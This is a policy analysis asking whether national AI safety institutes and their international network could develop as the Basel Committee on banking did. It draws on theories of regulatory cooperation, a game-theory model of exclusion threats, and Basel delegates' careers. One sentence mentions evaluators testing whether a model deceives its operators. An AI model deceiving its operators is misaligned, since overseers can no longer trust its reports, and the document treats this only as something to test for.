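# Whether national AI safety institutes resemble the central bank clubs behind Basel

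## The Basel Committee, the AI safety institutes and the five conditions

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that has met since 1975 and writes the capital rules most countries apply to their banks. It has no treaty behind it and cannot give orders to banks or governments. Since November 2023, more than a dozen governments have set up AI safety institutes, technical offices that test what advanced AI models can do, or have given that job to an existing office. Ten of these bodies now work together in an international network. Some people hope the network will develop as the Basel Committee did, from a small group of officials comparing notes into a body whose agreements shape a whole industry. Whether it can depends on which conditions made Basel work and how many of them the institutes meet.

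### Central banks, supervisors and the Committee

A central bank issues a country's money, sets its short-term interest rates and lends to commercial banks that run short of cash. A bank supervisor is a public authority that licenses banks, inspects them and can order them to change their practices. In some countries the central bank does both jobs, and in others a separate agency supervises the banks.

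Banks are fragile because they take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. If bad loans use up a bank's own funds (its capital), its depositors and other creditors may not get all their money back, so anyone who suspects this has a reason to get out first. The damage crosses borders because banks lend to and trade currencies with banks in other countries. A foreign bank that has lent to the failed one loses part of its loan. Another may have paid its half of a currency trade that morning and will not receive the other half. Even banks that have lost nothing may stop lending to each other until they know which banks have taken losses.

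Foreign branches add another problem. The home authority, in the country where the bank is based, may know little about what a branch does abroad, and the host authority, in the country where the branch operates, may know little about the health of the parent bank. Each can assume that the other is supervising the branch.

After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee. According to the Committee's own history, an early aim was that no banking establishment should escape supervision. The Committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

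Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members are central banks and organisations with direct authority to supervise banks. They send senior officials, such as a deputy governor or a head of supervision, who can commit their institutions. The Committee decides by consensus. It has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members' promises to put the standards into their domestic rules by an agreed date and to let other members review how well they have done so. Countries outside the Committee made no such promise, yet virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted its first capital standard. A small secretariat, mostly staff on loan from the members, works at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks.

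However, the Charter dates from 2013 and describes a mature body. A fair comparison is between the institutes and the Committee of the 1970s, which had not yet written any of the capital standards that made it famous.

### The institutes and their Network

Britain opened the first AI safety institute on 2 November 2023 (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The United States announced its own the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate specifically for the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers. In October 2024 the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, compared with roughly £100 million for the British one.

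The AI safety institutes mainly evaluate AI models, using structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might measure how much a model would help someone break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its operators. The results are most useful before the public gets the model, so the institutes seek pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its release.

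Others decide what happens after a worrying result. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. That is still the case, and the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. It depends on the goodwill of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The main exception among the institutes is the European Union's AI Office, which does an institute's work and is also a regulator.

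The institutes' names vary, and some have changed. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. "Institute" here refers to all of these bodies, whatever their names.

The institutes' joint body originated at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the founding members. Kenya had not signed but became a founding member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco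 on 21 and 22 November 2024. Its ten members, unchanged since then, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a forum for technical expertise and planned joint work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Its members made no binding commitments and were to share results "as appropriate". In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In this report, "the Network" refers to the group under either name.

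CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded their own institutes without joining the ten. China's absence matters most, because Chinese developers are close behind the leaders. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

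### What "a similar path" would mean

Basel's history falls into four stages, which give the comparison a definite meaning.

| Stage | Basel Committee | The Network in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials exchange information | Regular meetings from February 1975 | Under way since November 2024 |
| They divide responsibility for firms that cross borders | The Concordat, 1975 | No agreement |
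| They agree a common minimum standard | The 1988 Accord, July 1988 | Guidance on test methods, with no minimum |
| Countries put it into law and check each other | Deadline at the end of 1992; peer reviews from 2012 | Nothing yet to put into law |

The Concordat set out principles for how home and host authorities should share the supervision of banks' foreign branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures. The 1988 Accord, also called Basel I, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, which are calculated by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk and adding up the results. The stages overlapped. The Committee revised the Concordat in 1983, and in 1990, two years after the Accord, it returned to the first stage with a supplement on how supervisors should exchange information. Systematic peer review began in 2012, 24 years after the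 Accord.

The Network is at the first stage. Its members meet, compare methods and have tested models together. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes their third joint exercise. Some of the exchange is bilateral. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, under the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

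In July 2026 the Network completed its first joint guidance, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026). It grew out of eight points that members had agreed on by February, which the AI Security Institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For instance, members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives and should report their methods so that others can repeat the work. The guidance turns such points into steps for choosing, running and debugging automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers.

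It is useful practical advice, but it is not a minimum standard in Basel's sense. It is written for third-party evaluators, so it sets no requirements for developers, and it contains no score that a model must reach or stay below. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of AI agents, although the members plan to turn to agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its most telling omission is how to interpret results, since the plans the members announced in San Francisco in 2024 included shared approaches to interpreting tests. A common minimum would have to start with interpretation, because someone must say what result is bad enough to act on.

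The members have not divided responsibility either. In AI the United States is the home authority for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Britain is one of many hosts. An AI Concordat would settle which institute tests a new model first, whom it must tell, and when the others may rely on its findings. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, citing *Politico*. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. The Trump administration had dropped its request, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The home government made both decisions, and without a concordat the host had no agreed text to appeal to.

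The Basel Committee first met thirteen years before the 1988 Accord, so it is unsurprising that the two-year-old Network has no standard. The lack of a division of labour is more worrying, because Basel issued its Concordat, which divided supervisory duties, in the year it first met. This difference may arise because bank supervisors already had duties to divide, whereas most institutes have no duty to supervise anyone.

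The members' stated aims differ too. Basel Committee members commit in its Charter to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". The Seoul statement and the Network's mission statement contain no comparable promise, and NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" alongside good measurement science. The contrast is limited, because bank supervisors fight for their own banks whatever they have signed, and the Charter's wording came decades after the Committee's founding. Still, members can cite a signed promise when they object to another member's conduct.

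### Five conditions and three questions

People who explain Basel's success often credit five conditions.

Legal supervisory powers let an authority demand information from a firm, inspect it and make it change. Central bank independence means protection, in law or in practice, from orders by the government of the day; for an institute, the equivalent question is whether a minister or president can redirect its work. Officials from different countries share a professional culture when they have similar training and careers, and so use terms in the same way and agree on what counts as good work. Confidentiality norms are the rules and habits that let authorities share information about a firm without it reaching competitors or the press. A clear metric is a number that every country calculates in much the same way and for which a group can set a minimum. Basel's was the capital ratio, a bank's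 own funds divided by its risk-weighted assets.

All five conditions come from explaining one success after the fact. If a single club met all of them, we cannot determine from its history alone which ones contributed to its success, and some may have made no difference.

A club that lacks one of the five conditions has not necessarily failed before it starts. It matters whether the Committee needed that condition to begin, whether it needed it to agree on a standard, and whether it produced the condition itself through years of meetings and drafting. If the institutes lack something that Basel needed at the outset, their governments have to supply it. If the missing condition is one that the Committee developed along the way, the institutes may only need time and a reason to keep meeting.

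The example of a shared metric shows why what the Committee needed to begin work must be considered separately from what it needed for the 1988 Accord. The Committee met and wrote the Concordat without a common measure of capital. Its members did not broadly agree on weighting assets by risk until the 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis had made them fear that the big banks' capital was running low. They needed a shared metric for the Accord, which consists of a metric and a minimum, and they worked it out together.

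Confidentiality may have a similar history. Supervisors still needed a supplement in 1990 to improve the flow of information across borders, so the formal arrangements of 1975 cannot have been complete. But officials who trusted one another may have talked freely long before anyone wrote the rules down.

Legal powers look different, because a committee whose decisions have no legal force cannot grant its members the right to inspect a bank. Only national law can do that. The Committee could describe the powers a good supervisor should have, as it did in its Core Principles of 1997, and leave governments to legislate. The Network could publish a similar list for AI, but most of its members would fall short of it.

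## Theories of why national regulators agree on common rules

Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1980s about why bank supervisors from competing countries accepted common rules. Some credit trust among experts. Others point to the size of the American market, or to American banks that wanted their Japanese rivals to bear the same costs. The explanations differ on which of the five conditions mattered, and several depend on a factor outside those five.

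These theories all start from the fact that capital rules cost banks money. Suppose a bank's shareholders expect a return of 15% a year and its depositors accept 5%. If the bank must fund each $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits, the money costs it $5.80 a year. A foreign rival that needs only $4 of capital pays $5.40 and can lend more cheaply. A supervisor who tightens the rule alone makes the country's banks safer but drives some of their business abroad. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein called this the regulator's dilemma. By 1989, when Kapstein published *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, new financial instruments had also made national rules largely ineffective for monitoring the safety of global banks, so a supervisor acting alone achieved less than before.

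Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, pointed out that capital requirements generally became tighter. A theory has to explain why countries tightened their rules together instead of entering a race to the bottom, in which each country loosens its rules to win business from the others.

### Trust among experts

The most hopeful explanation is that officials persuade one another. *A New World Order* (Slaughter 2004) describes networks of regulators, judges and legislators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts. Some networks exchange information, some help members enforce the law, and some write common standards. No member can give the others orders, so they rely on information, persuasion and the wish to be well thought of. Officials who are persuaded can then use whatever powers their national law provides. Slaughter calls this a marriage of soft power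 among the members with hard power in each country.

She bases her view that persuasion works on research into small groups. Diamond merchants and sheep farmers enforce their own rules without courts because they know each other, meet repeatedly and can exclude anyone who cheats. She considers the Basel Committee the most obvious example of such a group among regulators. Its founders limited each member to two representatives, who met four times a year, held very similar beliefs about banking stability and freely pressured each other.

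Slaughter is cautious about how far such pressure goes. Governments hesitate to censure each other for fear of retaliation, so she finds it hard to imagine regulators expelling a colleague. They might cut off a misbehaving member's access to information the network has collected, but that would hurt only if members could not get it elsewhere, which is one way confidentiality norms could matter. She expects more from the promise of admission, since officials value membership of a prestigious group and will change their conduct to get in.

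One theory is that a network of regulators needs both a shared professional culture and legal powers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members, few enough for their officials to know each other well. But the British and American institutes cannot order a developer to do anything, even if a meeting convinces their officials that its model is dangerous.

Slaughter also describes how a network can help its members acquire powers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission signed cooperation agreements with foreign regulators and generally asked those with inadequate powers to obtain legislation expanding them. It also trained hundreds of foreign officials in American methods. The Commission already had the powers it was recommending, and it supervised the world's dominant securities market. In the Network, by contrast, the EU's AI Office has the comparable legal experience,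 but most of the firms worth regulating are American.

Trust can also serve the industry. *Club governance and the making of global financial rules* (Tsingou, 2015) studies the Group of Thirty, which is part think tank and part advocacy group. Drawing on more than 80 interviews from 1998 to 2010, it finds that members' prestige, sense of honour and record of policy work helped them set agendas and build consensus. The group also gave private interests a way to influence the rules. People who agree on good practice can write a standard quickly, but that standard may suit the banks. The Group of Thirty is separate from the Basel Committee, so the study is evidence about central bankers' professional circles, and only indirectly about why they signed the 1988 Accord.

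### Power and a common purpose

Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, wrote that central bankers in the early 1980s shared a fear that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe and force governments into a massive rescue. But they did not at first agree on a remedy. Kapstein attributed the eventual capital standard to the political power of the United States and Britain, combined with a purpose the two countries shared. He stopped short of calling central bankers an "epistemic community", a term for experts whose common knowledge and beliefs give them influence over policy.

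Trust alone does not easily explain the Basel capital standard. By the early 1980s the Basel Committee had been meeting for years, with the small membership and regular contact that Slaughter emphasises, but it had no common capital standard. Kapstein also points to two governments that wanted the same remedy and could put others at a disadvantage if they refused it.

The United States and Britain are also the obvious candidates to lead on AI. But after their dispute in September 2026 over British testers' access to new American models, they do not seem close to a common purpose in Kapstein's sense.

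### A market that others cannot ignore

Simmons gives cooperation a smaller role. In her theory, one financial centre is so large that its regulators can adopt a rule for domestic reasons and keep it whatever other countries do. Regulators elsewhere must then decide how to respond. The United States was the dominant centre, with Britain close behind. About 85% of the world's currency trades involved the dollar when she wrote, and more than 550 international banks operated in London.

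What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule, and on whether their refusal would harm the dominant centre.

| | Other countries gain by copying | Other countries gain by diverging |
|---|---|---|
| **Divergence would harm the centre** | Market pressure spreads the rule, and an international body provides information and training | The centre applies political pressure, often through an international body that monitors and punishes |
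| **Divergence would do the centre little harm** | The rule spreads piecemeal, with little need for an international body | Countries keep different rules |

Simmons treats bank capital as a case in which weak banks abroad posed a risk to American banks and other countries had a reason to copy the American rule. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks made up about 58% of total assets at banks in the countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements, so American banks were exposed to weak banks abroad. Other countries had a reason to copy the rule because a bank's trading partners cannot easily see how sound it is, so they treat strict regulation in its home country as a sign of quality. In 1995 the governor of Australia's central bank said that once the G10 central banks had adopted capital requirements, other countries faced considerable market pressure to follow or have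 their banks regarded as inferior.

The spread of the 8% minimum supports her. Many developing countries adopted it although they had not taken part in the negotiations and had no obligation to comply. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), which examined eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, found that concern for reputation and competition pushed governments towards international standards. This happened even where banks were small and had not expanded abroad, although domestic politics and a country's particular ties to global finance affected the result. Peer pressure inside the Committee cannot explain much of this, because these countries were not members. Slaughter notes that the Committee invited outside central bankers to larger conferences, but this was a weak substitute for membership.

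If Simmons is right, a clear metric matters more than a shared culture, because banks and investors must be able to see who complies. It also matters who loses when a firm is unsafe. A bank that lends to a badly run bank can lose its own money, so it has a reason to check how the borrower is run. A company that buys access to an AI model also has reason to check that the model is reliable and will not leak its data. It has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger attack someone else. Even with a good metric, customers would probably reward AI developers more for reliability than for preventing misuse.

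### Legislatures, banks and foreign rivals

Simmons starts with the American rule and traces it to trouble among American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. Other scholars have examined the politics behind the rule more closely.

David Singer, in a 2004 article and in *Regulating Capital* (2007), argued that a regulator must satisfy both the legislature and the industry. Legislators leave the regulator alone while banks are both sound and profitable. They demand tougher rules after a crisis, and domestic banks that lose business to foreign competitors complain to legislators. If both happen at once, the regulator cannot satisfy everyone with a national rule, but can seek a common international standard, which makes the banks safer without putting them at a disadvantage.

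The American debate of the 1980s fits this description well. Oatley reports in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest US commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not service their debts. To help, the International Monetary Fund needed 47% more resources, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded higher capital requirements for the banks. The banks replied that their foreign rivals, particularly Japanese ones, already had easier rules. Congress then linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

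Politicians had demanded action and set the terms on which supervisors could take it, so central bank independence does not easily explain Basel. Independence may still have given supervisors room to negotiate the details, and Singer's theory assumes they have some autonomy, because they act out of fear of losing it. Most AI institutes have no rule-making power that a legislature could threaten to take away.

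Oatley and Nabors (1998) argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the United States used the Accord to shift income from Japanese to American commercial banks, and that the agreement offered no joint gains. In their account, other countries accepted it only after the United States had used its market power to prevent them from carrying on as before. The best-known example of that power is the 1987 deal between American and British authorities on a common definition of capital, which raised the prospect that they would keep out foreign banks that fell short.

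Simmons agrees with Oatley that harmonisation often left other countries worse off, but she assumes that American regulators would have kept their rule even if nobody had followed. If Congress made tougher rules conditional on an international agreement, as in Oatley's account, the United States was not willing to go first without one. Oatley's sequence seems to explain better how the negotiations started, while Simmons explains better why the standard later spread so far. The claim that there were no joint gains is harder to accept. Banks in different countries had so much money on deposit with each other that Japanese banks also stood to gain from a lower risk of collapse elsewhere, although this gain may not have covered their extra costs.

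The 1988 Accord cannot settle these arguments, because scholars devised most of the theories with it in mind and all of them are consistent with it. A theory can explain how a condition could lead officials to agree, but finding out whether it did requires cases in which the theories predict different outcomes. One such case is what happened to the Accord after countries adopted it.

### When interests conflict

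The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues, against Slaughter, that peer pressure did not keep the Committee's members applying its capital standard strictly. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a summary of his argument on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he says that capital levels rose around the world in the early 1990s, but that banks then gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply the rules more loosely, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it. Its next capital standard, Basel II, relied heavily on the banks' own methods of managing risk.

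Verdier argues that regulators answer to people at home. When a standard would help one country's firms and hurt another's, their officials bargain as hard as diplomats would, but with less to offer. A trade negotiator can give way on steel in return for a concession on farming, while a bank supervisor can offer concessions only on bank supervision. The members therefore weaken the standard until everyone can accept it, or the most powerful countries impose the version they prefer. Afterwards, firms press their regulators to bend the rules, and the network cannot enforce them.

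Verdier found that networks of regulators do better when their members want the same thing. Securities regulators in developed markets have helped each other pursue fraud cases, and competition authorities have reduced delays when several countries review the same merger.

*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, defends regulatory networks by arguing that treaties and international courts fail too, and that helping countries to coordinate is a real achievement. Specialists may also notice chances to coordinate that diplomats would miss. These points are fair, but the post also concedes that the Basel Committee and its sister networks had made almost no international response to the financial crisis then under way, and it gives networks only qualified support.

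In *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, Verdier (2013) sorted financial cooperation by its aims and found that regulators had largely succeeded at two of them. They had helped each other supervise firms across borders, which is the purpose of the Basel Concordat, and had removed barriers to business by aligning some of their requirements. They had done badly at raising standards in countries that resisted, sustaining joint increases in safety requirements, and handling crises in which each country takes what it can. The 1988 Accord was a major exception to these failures, but it weakened over time. Initiatives usually succeeded when one of three groups (regulators, the financial industry or the governments of great powers) strongly supported them and the other two at least acquiesced.

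Writing guidance on how to run tests is one of the Network's easier tasks. Every institute gains if the others report their methods clearly, and no developer loses sales. A common minimum standard would be harder to agree on, since a developer whose model failed it might have to delay release while a competitor's model went on sale. Progress on test methods is therefore weak evidence that the members could agree on a minimum standard.

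Oatley, who is sceptical of common standards, accepts that countries may need to agree on who oversees a multinational bank, but thinks they can do so without adopting the same rules. The institutes could likewise divide up testing under an AI Concordat without first agreeing on what counts as a pass. But the British dispute with Washington was about access to new models, which is valuable in itself, so even dividing up the testing could cause conflict between members.

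### A threat of exclusion, with numbers

Several of these theories rely on the threat that a country with strict rules will shut out firms from a country with lax ones. A simple game theory model shows when this threat works.

Two countries each choose strict or lax rules for their firms. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3, because their firms are safe and compete on equal terms. If both are lax, each gets 1. If only one is lax, its firms win business from rivals with higher costs, so it gets 4 and the strict country gets 0.

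In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better with lax rules whatever the other does. A country gets a payoff of 4 from lax rules and 3 from strict rules if the other is strict, or 1 from lax rules and 0 from strict rules if the other is lax. Both countries therefore choose lax rules and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were strict. Promising to be strict does not solve the problem, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

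If a strict country shuts out firms from a lax one, and this lowers the lax country's payoff by 2, then a lax country facing a strict one gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get from being strict. If one country commits to strict rules first, the other will therefore adopt them too, and both will get 3.

| Cost of exclusion to the lax country | Lax rules against a strict country pay | Strict rules against a strict country pay | What the other country does | What the country that moved first gets |
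|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Stays lax | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | Stays lax | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Becomes strict | 3 |

If the penalty for exclusion is only 0.5, the effect disappears because the other country stays lax, so neither country has a reason to go first. With these payoffs, the penalty must be greater than 1 for the effect to occur, because a country gains 1 by being lax when the other is strict.

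Trust still has a role. Even with a penalty of 2, lax rules remain the best reply to a lax country, since they yield 1 and strict rules yield 0. If the two countries must choose at the same time, each needs confidence that the other will be strict. Regular meetings between officials who know each other can provide that confidence. Such meetings would not have been enough in the original game unless the disapproval of foreign colleagues lowered a government's payoff by more than 1. Slaughter and Kapstein could therefore both be right, with power changing what countries want and trust helping them act on it.

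Oatley and Nabors's version needs different payoffs. Suppose the follower gets only 0.5 when both countries have strict rules, less than the 1 it got when both were lax. If exclusion lowers its payoff from staying lax against a strict country by 4, to 0, the follower adopts strict rules but ends up worse off than when both countries were lax. An agreement therefore doesn't prove that everyone gained from it.

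The lax country must also believe the threat. Suppose the strict country's payoff is −1 if it shuts out foreign firms, because its own people lose services they need, and 0 if it leaves its market open. The lax country can work this out and will ignore the threat, unless the strict country has committed itself in advance, for example with a law that applies automatically.

These points suggest a sixth condition, mutual market access. Members need to have firms in each other's markets and be able to exclude those firms without too much harm to themselves. The legal power to refuse a foreign firm a licence is only part of this, because it gives a supervisor no influence over a government whose firms do not want one.

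### Where the banks were and where the AI developers are

The Basel Committee met this condition in the 1980s. The G10 countries were home to most of the world's large international banks, and those banks operated in each other's financial centres. Japanese banks captured more than a third of international lending during the decade, so Japan had a lot to lose from a common standard. But it also had a lot to lose from exclusion, since an international bank could hardly do without New York and London. Even in the 1990s, according to Simmons, the biggest foreign banks kept more assets in the United States and Britain than anywhere else. The threat of exclusion was credible because American and British banks could take over much of the business of any bank that their authorities turned away.

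AI development is far more concentrated in one country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. The next strongest group of developers is Chinese and includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Apart from the United States, the Network's members have few frontier developers. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned.

Within the Network, American firms operate in the other members' markets, but few firms from those countries operate in the United States. The United States could threaten to exclude British or Japanese models, but few companies would suffer. If the other members excluded American models, their own businesses and public bodies would lose some of the best tools available, and the closest substitutes are often Chinese. Their position resembles the game in which a country would lose 1 by carrying out its threat, so nobody believes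 it.

The members could probably agree on a rule that the United States wanted, because most of them have no large developers to protect, but they would struggle to agree on one it opposed. Simmons's theory describes this situation better than Slaughter's, although American authorities would first have to adopt a demanding rule at home.

American developers would probably object that such a rule helped their Chinese competitors, much as American banks complained about Japanese banks in the 1980s. That complaint led to an international agreement because Japan sat on the Basel Committee and American and British authorities could put pressure on its banks. China is outside the Network, so the same complaint could instead stop the American rule.

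Bringing China in by threatening exclusion would be difficult because many of the leading Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A supervisor can refuse a foreign bank the licence it needs to open a branch. A government can forbid companies to sell a service that uses an open model, but it cannot easily stop people from running copies they already have. A developer that gives its model away also loses less revenue when a foreign market closes.

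The second is that the two countries already keep out many of each other's AI products because of security concerns and rivalry. OpenAI and Anthropic have long kept their services closed to users in China. A penalty changes a country's behaviour only if the country can avoid it by changing its rules. Suppose that, in the game, exclusion lowers a country's payoff by 2 whether it is strict or lax. Against a strict country, it then gets 1 for being strict and 2 for being lax, so it stays lax. To gain any influence this way, the United States would have to offer access in return for stricter rules, which would mean reversing restrictions it imposed for other purposes.

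Talks between the US and Chinese governments would be another route, but the two governments were not drawing closer in the summer of 2026. A Brookings briefing for a dialogue on 23 July was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A standard agreed only by the ten members would exclude the main competitors of the firms it covered, whereas the 1988 Accord covered Japan's banks from the start.

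Arguably, a large market can set terms of entry even if it has no large developers of its own. The EU, for example, can already attach legal duties to the supply of advanced models in its territory. A developer that would lose more by leaving the EU market than by complying has a reason to comply, whatever its own government thinks. The threat is also easier to believe when it is written into law, because officials do not have to decide each time whether to carry it out.

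How far the EU's AI rules reach beyond Europe depends on what they require. If the EU demanded changes in how developers train a model, a company would probably make the changes once and sell the same model everywhere, because training is expensive. If the EU demanded filters on what users can ask, the company could apply them in Europe alone. It could also release its newest model later in Europe than elsewhere.

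Few other members could do the same. A developer could leave Kenya or Singapore without losing much revenue, and even Britain would have to worry about developers leaving. Several members acting together would have a larger market to offer, but they would first have to agree on the terms, and each would be tempted to abandon them to get the newest models early. The United States could also treat European conditions as a trade barrier and retaliate against European firms in other industries, such as cars or wine. AI officials would then have little to bargain with because, like Verdier's bank supervisors, they have no authority over those industries.

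## Shared professional culture in histories and staff records

If trust among officials helped produce the Basel standards, the records should show who those officials were, how often they met and how long they stayed. Historians have studied the Committee's minutes and its members' careers. The institutes' records are much thinner, because the oldest is three years old, but they show where some staff came from and which tools and methods they share.

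The standard history, Charles Goodhart's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* (2011), covers the years up to 1997 and draws on special access to the Committee's archives and interviews with many of its key members. Goodhart was something of an insider. He worked from 1968 to 1985 at the Bank of England, which supplied the Committee's first two chairmen, and the central banker Paul Tucker, in an endorsement, called him a "friend and colleague of many of the key protagonists". Such ties give a historian information that outsiders lack, but may also lead him to see friendship where others would see pressure.

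However, Goodhart told Enria and Duarte Neves (2025) in an interview that Britain and the United States developed the 1988 Accord partly to protect themselves against Japanese banks. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) provides a check on his account. It draws on several archives and reconstructs the careers of 50 people who attended the Committee.

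### Governors who knew each other and supervisors who did not

Central bank governors had met regularly at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) since the 1930s, apart from a break around the Second World War. In the 1960s they used these meetings to arrange loans to support each other's currencies. *Overview of the History of Banking Supervision* (Sato, 2024) describes the BIS as a neutral place where officials could discuss finance apart from wider politics.

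The governors who founded the Basel Committee belonged to an established circle, but most of the supervisors they sent to it did not. According to Drach, the Committee was originally meant to help people who did not know each other very well exchange ideas and information, not to harmonise their rules.

Supervisors from the six countries of the European Economic Community had already formed the Groupe de Contact in 1972. The European Commission describes its members as middle managers who supervised banks day to day. The group had no formal tie to any European institution. According to a 2015 European Central Bank speech, it was the first committee to discuss individual banks confidentially.

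At least seven members of the Basel Committee also belonged to the Groupe de Contact at some point. One of them, Huib Muller of the Dutch central bank, wrote the May 1975 paper that became the Concordat. The Committee sent its version to the governors that autumn. It kept the wording vague to avoid long negotiations, and much of the text described what supervisors were already doing.

Frequent meetings did not always lead to agreement. Mourlon-Druol, in *Banking Union in Historical Perspective*, describes 21 meetings between 1969 and late 1973 at which government experts tried to agree on a single banking directive for the EEC. They began by discussing what a bank was and never reached a compromise. Britain, which joined the later meetings, had no system for authorising banks in advance. A Bank of England official wrote that the draft's philosophy was "diametrically opposed" to Britain's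 informal supervision.

These experts met more often than the Basel Committee later did, but they were negotiating a law that would force some countries to change their systems. The Groupe de Contact compared experiences and did not try to change any country's rules. Officials seem to build a common outlook more easily when they are not bargaining over the law.

### How long the members stayed

The Basel Committee had held 24 meetings by February 1982, usually of two days each. Someone who attended them all would have spent about 48 days with the other members, in addition to the chairman's dinners. But few people attended them all. Goodhart counted 127 people who came between 1975 and 1987, seven of them from the BIS. The other 120 filled two seats for each of twelve countries, so the average delegate held a seat for about 2.6 of those 13 years.

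| Country | Delegates, 1975–1987 | Average time in a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4 | 6.5 years |
| France | 7 | 3.7 years |
| Britain, without chairmen and secretaries | 10 | 2.6 years |
| Switzerland | 10 | 2.6 years |
| Japan | 22 | 1.2 years |
| United States | 22 | 1.2 years |

The averages are rough because countries occasionally sent more than two people, as the United States did, but they still undermine the idea that Basel worked because the same few people met for years. The Committee did have a stable core, including Manfred Schneider of the German supervisory office, a member from 1975 to 1990, and Peter Cooke, who chaired it from 1977 until the Accord. But delegates changed most often for the United States and Japan, the two countries with the sharpest conflict over capital. Long acquaintance between their delegates is unlikely to explain why they settled it.

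The delegates' home institutions were more stable. François Heyvaert worked at Belgium's central bank from 1941 to 1982, and Gérard Aubanel at France's from 1945 to 1983. Japanese delegates changed quickly because their employers regularly rotated officials between posts. When a delegate left the Committee, the home institution often still employed the delegate and held the files.

The members had no common academic training. Drach traced the education of 34 of them and found that 22 had studied law and 20 economics, including seven who had studied both. Only three had a confirmed doctorate in economics. Nobody offered training specific to banking supervision, so the members had learned it at work. Some had also learned how foreign colleagues worked. Two French delegates, for example, had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on loan from their employers.

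Thirteen of the 50 delegates had worked in the private sector at some point, including four of the seven Americans whose careers Drach could trace but only one of the seven French delegates. John Heimann spent about twenty years at investment firms before he became an American bank regulator in 1977, and he later joined Merrill Lynch. These proportions are uncertain, because successful people's biographies are easier to find and Drach found almost none for Japan.

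### What a shared outlook achieved

The Committee's work on consolidated supervision shows what a common outlook could achieve. Supervisors had often judged a bank without counting its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a bank has $98 of loans, a $2 stake in a foreign subsidiary and $8 of capital, so its capital is 8% of its assets. If the subsidiary has lent $50, the whole group has $148 of loans and the same $8 of capital, or 5.4%. The $2 stake adds no capital to the group because the money came from the parent.

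Hugo Coljé of the Dutch central bank wrote a paper on this problem for the Groupe de Contact and presented it to the Basel Committee in October 1977. During 1978 most members quickly agreed that supervisors should look at the whole group, and spent their time on technical questions such as how to treat minority stakes. The Swedish delegate could not convince his colleagues at home, so he wanted the Committee to send the governors a report supporting the idea. The Committee sent one, and the governors strongly endorsed the method in December.

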